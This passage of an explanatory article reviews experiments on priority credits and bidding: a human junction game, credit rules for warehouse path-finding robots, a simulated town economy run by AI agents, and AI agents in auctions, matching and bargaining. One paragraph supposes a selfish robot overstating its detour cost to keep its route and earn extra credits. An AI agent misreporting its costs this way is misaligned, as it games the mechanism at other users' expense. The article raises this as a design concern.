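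Credits improved the outcome at nearly every rank, but fewer than nine people in ten did better than they could have expected from coin tosses. Coin tosses would have given each person half of their own total urgency on average, and the typical member of the third-lowest tenth still scored below that, so at least a quarter of participants did worse. The better-off half gained 24 to 32 percent, depending on the version of the game.

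The researchers originally planned to measure fairness by the standard deviation of scores. They dropped this measure because a system in which everyone does equally badly would count as fairer than one in which everyone does better by different amounts. The objection is sound, but they chose their main test of fairness after registering the study.

### How people saved and spent

The most common mistake was bidding too much when a round hardly mattered. Across all groups, the median bid was 4 credits when urgency was high and 3 when it was low, so a bid revealed little about who was in a hurry. (A recording error lost some losing bids, so the true figures may be slightly lower.)

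Participants bid like patient agents with a discount factor between 0.8 and 0.98 when their need was urgent, and like impatient agents with a discount factor of 0.6 when it wasn't, so no single discount factor describes their behavior. The earlier simulations of mixed populations may not capture how people fall behind, because they give each agent one fixed level of patience.

The most successful tenth of participants bid like patient agents in both situations, while the least successful tenth bid about the same whether or not their need was urgent. Participants whose bids differed from the equilibrium by about 1 credit on average achieved almost the full equilibrium gain, and those off by about 2 credits achieved roughly half.

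Practice didn't help much, since gains were about the same in both halves of the game, but training may help more. Elokda and colleagues repeated one version of the game with 28 graduate students from a class in applied game theory. Their median gain was 37 percent, versus 13 percent for the online participants. (A median can exceed the 33 percent limit in the table because that limit applies to the average.) The students aren't typical drivers, but the result suggests that participants who understand the system could gain a lasting advantage over those who don't.

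A simpler system might narrow that gap. Elokda and colleagues cite an experiment by Engelmann and Grimm in which people received 20 tokens to use over 40 rounds, half of which were urgent on average. They came close to the best possible result. However, the designer can't issue the right number of tokens without knowing how often needs are urgent. In Elokda and colleagues' simulations, issuing about half or twice the right number still achieved around half the possible gain, which is more than the online participants managed by bidding. The simulated players made no mistakes, though, so the comparison favors the tokens.

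Software could also do the bidding. Elokda and colleagues suggest that people decide whether to bid and a program sets the amount. Google's chip market already works somewhat like this. According to Sivan and colleagues, it gives teams an automated bidding algorithm and has several thousand daily users. If every team uses the same algorithm, skill at bidding should matter less, although teams can still differ in how well they judge the value of their work.

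### What the cap prevented

Every group had the same cap and the same equal redistribution, so the experiment can't show what effect either rule had. The cap alone ruled out serious concentration. It limited each person to 18 of the group's 180 credits, or 10 percent, and kept the Gini coefficient from exceeding 0.5.

The dropouts became hoarders by accident. They kept receiving their share of the pool and never spent it, so their balances rose to the cap and stayed there. Without a cap, a single dropout would hold about 42 percent of all credits after 50 rounds if the other 19 members of the group paid a fifth of their credits into the pool each round, which is roughly what the median bids suggest.

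Somebody who came back after 50 rounds could outbid everyone else for a while. In a real system, people will go on holiday, forget their passwords or lose interest, so designers should expect some accidental hoarding.

Elokda and colleagues also checked whether the distribution of balances settled down. After about five rounds, it changed from round to round about as much as in equilibrium simulations. This stability makes the game predictable for participants, but it could occur whether or not the same people stayed rich.

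### Robots that give way

Software agents can follow a credit rule exactly. In *Karma Mechanisms for Decentralised, Cooperative Multi Agent Path Finding*, simulated warehouse robots pick up items and deliver them on a grid, and must avoid running into each other. When two planned routes collide, the robots compare scores, as described earlier. The score of robot $i$ is

$$s_i=\Delta_i+\tau k_i,$$

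where $\Delta_i$ is the number of extra time steps a detour would cost it, $k_i$ is its credit balance and $\tau$ is a weight that the designer chooses. The robot with the lower score takes the detour and gains as many credits as the detour costs in time steps, while the other loses the same number. Balances start at 0 and can be negative.

Suppose $\tau=0.5$, and robots A and B collide twice. Each time, a detour would add 2 steps to A's path or 3 steps to B's. At the first collision, A has the lower score and takes the detour, which leaves A with 2 credits and B with −2. At the second, A's score is $2+1=3$ and B's is $3-1=2$, so B takes the detour. The robots share the delay, but it totals 5 steps instead of the 4 it would have been if A had given way both times.

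The study compared this rule with three others:

1. Under token-passing, robots plan one after another, and each has to avoid the routes already planned.
2. Under the egoistic rule, the robot that another asks to give way agrees only if the detour costs it nothing.
3. Under the altruistic rule, the robot with the shorter detour gives way. This is the credit rule with $\tau=0$.

Each simulation ran for 100 time steps on a grid of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 or 15 × 15 cells. Token-passing completed the fewest tasks. The credit rule was about as fast on average as the egoistic and altruistic rules, but its delivery times varied less from task to task. The paper shows this reduction in box plots but doesn't quantify it. Raising $\tau$ too far made deliveries slower, because robots with short detours kept their routes while robots with long ones went around. The researchers chose $\tau$ = 0.5 as a compromise.

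These priority credits have little chance to build up because a robot's balance returns to 0 whenever it picks up a new item. The reset works like an expiry date, but it also cancels debts, and a robot that gives way just before a pickup can lose the credits it earned. The study didn't test a version without the reset, so it can't show how much concentration the reset prevented. Its conclusion leaves balance limits, redistribution, resets and the choice between pay-to-peer and paying everyone for later work.

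The robots also reported their costs honestly. A selfish robot could overstate its detour, which would let it keep its route more often and earn extra credits whenever it still had to give way. Delivery robots from competing companies would have a reason to do this, unlike robots that belong to one warehouse.

### A town of AI agents

AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, choose their own actions and may not follow any formula. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 such agents. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some ran businesses. Money entered only through tourists and a government account, and left only through the government. The researchers confirmed that their records accounted for every rupee.

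The study used ordinary money rather than priority credits and set no cap or decay, but it followed the distribution of wealth for unusually long. The table shows the results for three durations. The rank correlation compares agents' wealth rankings at the start and the end. It is 1 if every agent keeps its place, and close to 0 if an agent's starting place doesn't help predict its final one.

| Simulated weeks | Runs | Gini coefficient at the end | Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | Rank correlation | Agents who moved to a different fifth |
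|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.672 | 58% | 0.96 | 21% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.654 | 54% | 0.83 | 45% |
| 26 | 1 | 0.643 | 51% | 0.75 | 46% |

The wealth ranking had barely changed after two weeks, and a shorter study might have made it look fixed. In the longer runs, some agents changed rank and inequality was slightly lower. If chance alone had reshuffled the agents, 80 percent would have moved to a different fifth of the ranking, so most of the inequality still came from the starting positions. The 26-week result comes from a single run and could be unusual.

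The agents also spent very little. In one set of runs, the government gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each. Nearly two weeks later, they still held 97 percent of the money. Regmi and colleagues estimate that the agents spent 3 to 4 percent, whereas human households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall. Two weeks may be too short for a fair comparison, but agents that saved priority credits this way would be hoarding them. This grant was the only redistribution the study tested, and because it went to random agents rather than poor ones, it doesn't show whether redistribution reduces concentration.

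Replacing the main language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b raised the Gini coefficient by 6 percent, lowered median wealth by 23 percent, and increased the number of agents that moved between fifths by 62 percent. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on any of these measures, although that comparison used only six pairs of runs. A cap or tax tuned for one model might therefore be badly set after an upgrade.

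### Markets without equilibrium

Equilibrium predictions are also unreliable for AI agents in much simpler markets. In a 1962 experiment, the economist Vernon Smith had people trade in a double auction, where buyers and sellers post offers until somebody accepts. Nobody knew what the others would pay, but prices settled within a few rounds near the level where supply equals demand. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 11 AI buyers and 11 AI sellers, ten times for each of three models.

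In equilibrium, traders would make six trades per round at a price of $2.00. Price dispersion in the table is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Price dispersion in round 1 | Price dispersion in round 5 | Trades in round 5 | Share of possible gains achieved in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith's experiment) | 11.8 | 3.5 | 6 | not given |
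| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 72% |

Only the smallest model showed the steady convergence seen in people. GPT-5.4 agents tended to improve their offers one cent at a time and wait until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed, so rounds often ended before profitable trades took place. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more time might have produced more trades, and that their experiment wasn't designed to show whether smaller models trade better in general.

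The agents had no credits to save and each received a new unit to buy or sell every round, so the study can't show concentration. It also tested no cap, decay or redistribution. The study is relevant to how credit systems are designed, because a designer who calculates a tax rate from equilibrium bids is relying on behavior that these models didn't show even when the good was identical in every round.

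*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses an auction that looks closer to a priority system. AI agents repeatedly divide a fixed resource in proportion to their bids, so if two agents bid 3 and 1 for 100 units, they get 75 and 25. But an agent can bid any amount in any round and has no balance to spend from, so it can't save up for later control.

An agent's honesty may also depend on its model. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines rules that assign agents to places according to their stated preferences. The results were closer to what the designer intended when the rules made honesty the best policy, but the increase in truthfulness under such rules varied by model. The study does not cover repeated participation, which credits depend on.

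### Bargaining between unequal agents

If users rely on AI agents to bid for them, as in the auctions that Tomašev and colleagues propose, those with better agents may get more of the resource. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how unequal ability affects bargaining. One AI agent tried to buy a product, such as a phone, a car or a house, and another tried to sell it for as much as possible. The researchers compared strong and weak agents, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent, using 39 negotiations that every pair of models had completed successfully.

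| Weaker model | Change in price when it buys from DeepSeek-R1 | Change in price when it sells to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.1% | −14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.2% | −7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.1% | −6.9% |

The changes are relative to the average price when DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself. Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers, and the sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage than their prices. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14 percent price cut reduces the profit from $20 to $6. All these models are now old, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for current agents.

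Zhu and colleagues used dollars, gave each buyer a fixed budget for a single purchase and tested no remedy for concentration. A similar gap in a credit auction would create a lasting disadvantage but not necessarily a growing one. Suppose two agents receive the same income from the pool, and one pays 2 percent more for each win. That agent will keep winning about 2 percent less often, but its income won't shrink. If agents could sell credits to each other, a weak agent might also lose 7 to 14 percent on each sale, which would reduce its balance directly.

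One mistake that buyers made in the study could even limit concentration of control. Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price too soon, and their discounts were up to 9 percentage points smaller than those of buyers with tight budgets. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a buyer with little money can't accept a high price. But if AI agents with large credit balances make the same mistake, they will overpay for priority, and pay-to-pool will pass the excess on to everyone else.

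### Testing a cap directly

None of these experiments compared a system with a cap, decay or redistribution to an otherwise identical system without it. The junction game with people could easily be adapted to do this. Half the groups would keep the cap of 18 credits and half would have no cap. To make hoarding equally common in both, each group could include one automated player that always bids 0 for the first 40 rounds and then spends freely. The researchers would record the largest balance in each group and how many urgent contests the other players lose in the last ten rounds.

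Such a test needs more groups than the original experiment had. Concentration is a property of a whole group, so each group of 20 people provides only one measurement. Elokda and colleagues calculated that five groups per version are enough to detect a difference reliably only if a group from one version beats a group from the other in at least 95 percent of comparisons. By the same formula, detecting a difference that appears in 75 percent of comparisons takes 17 groups per version. This would require about 650 people and cost roughly $6,200 at the average pay in the original experiment.

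Before recruiting people, researchers could have AI agents play the same game with different caps, decay rates and taxes. Elokda and colleagues have published the code for their experiment, and Struski and colleagues have published their code for AI traders. The town simulation suggests repeating such a test with several models and running it for a long time, since most of the movement in the wealth ranking happened after the second week.
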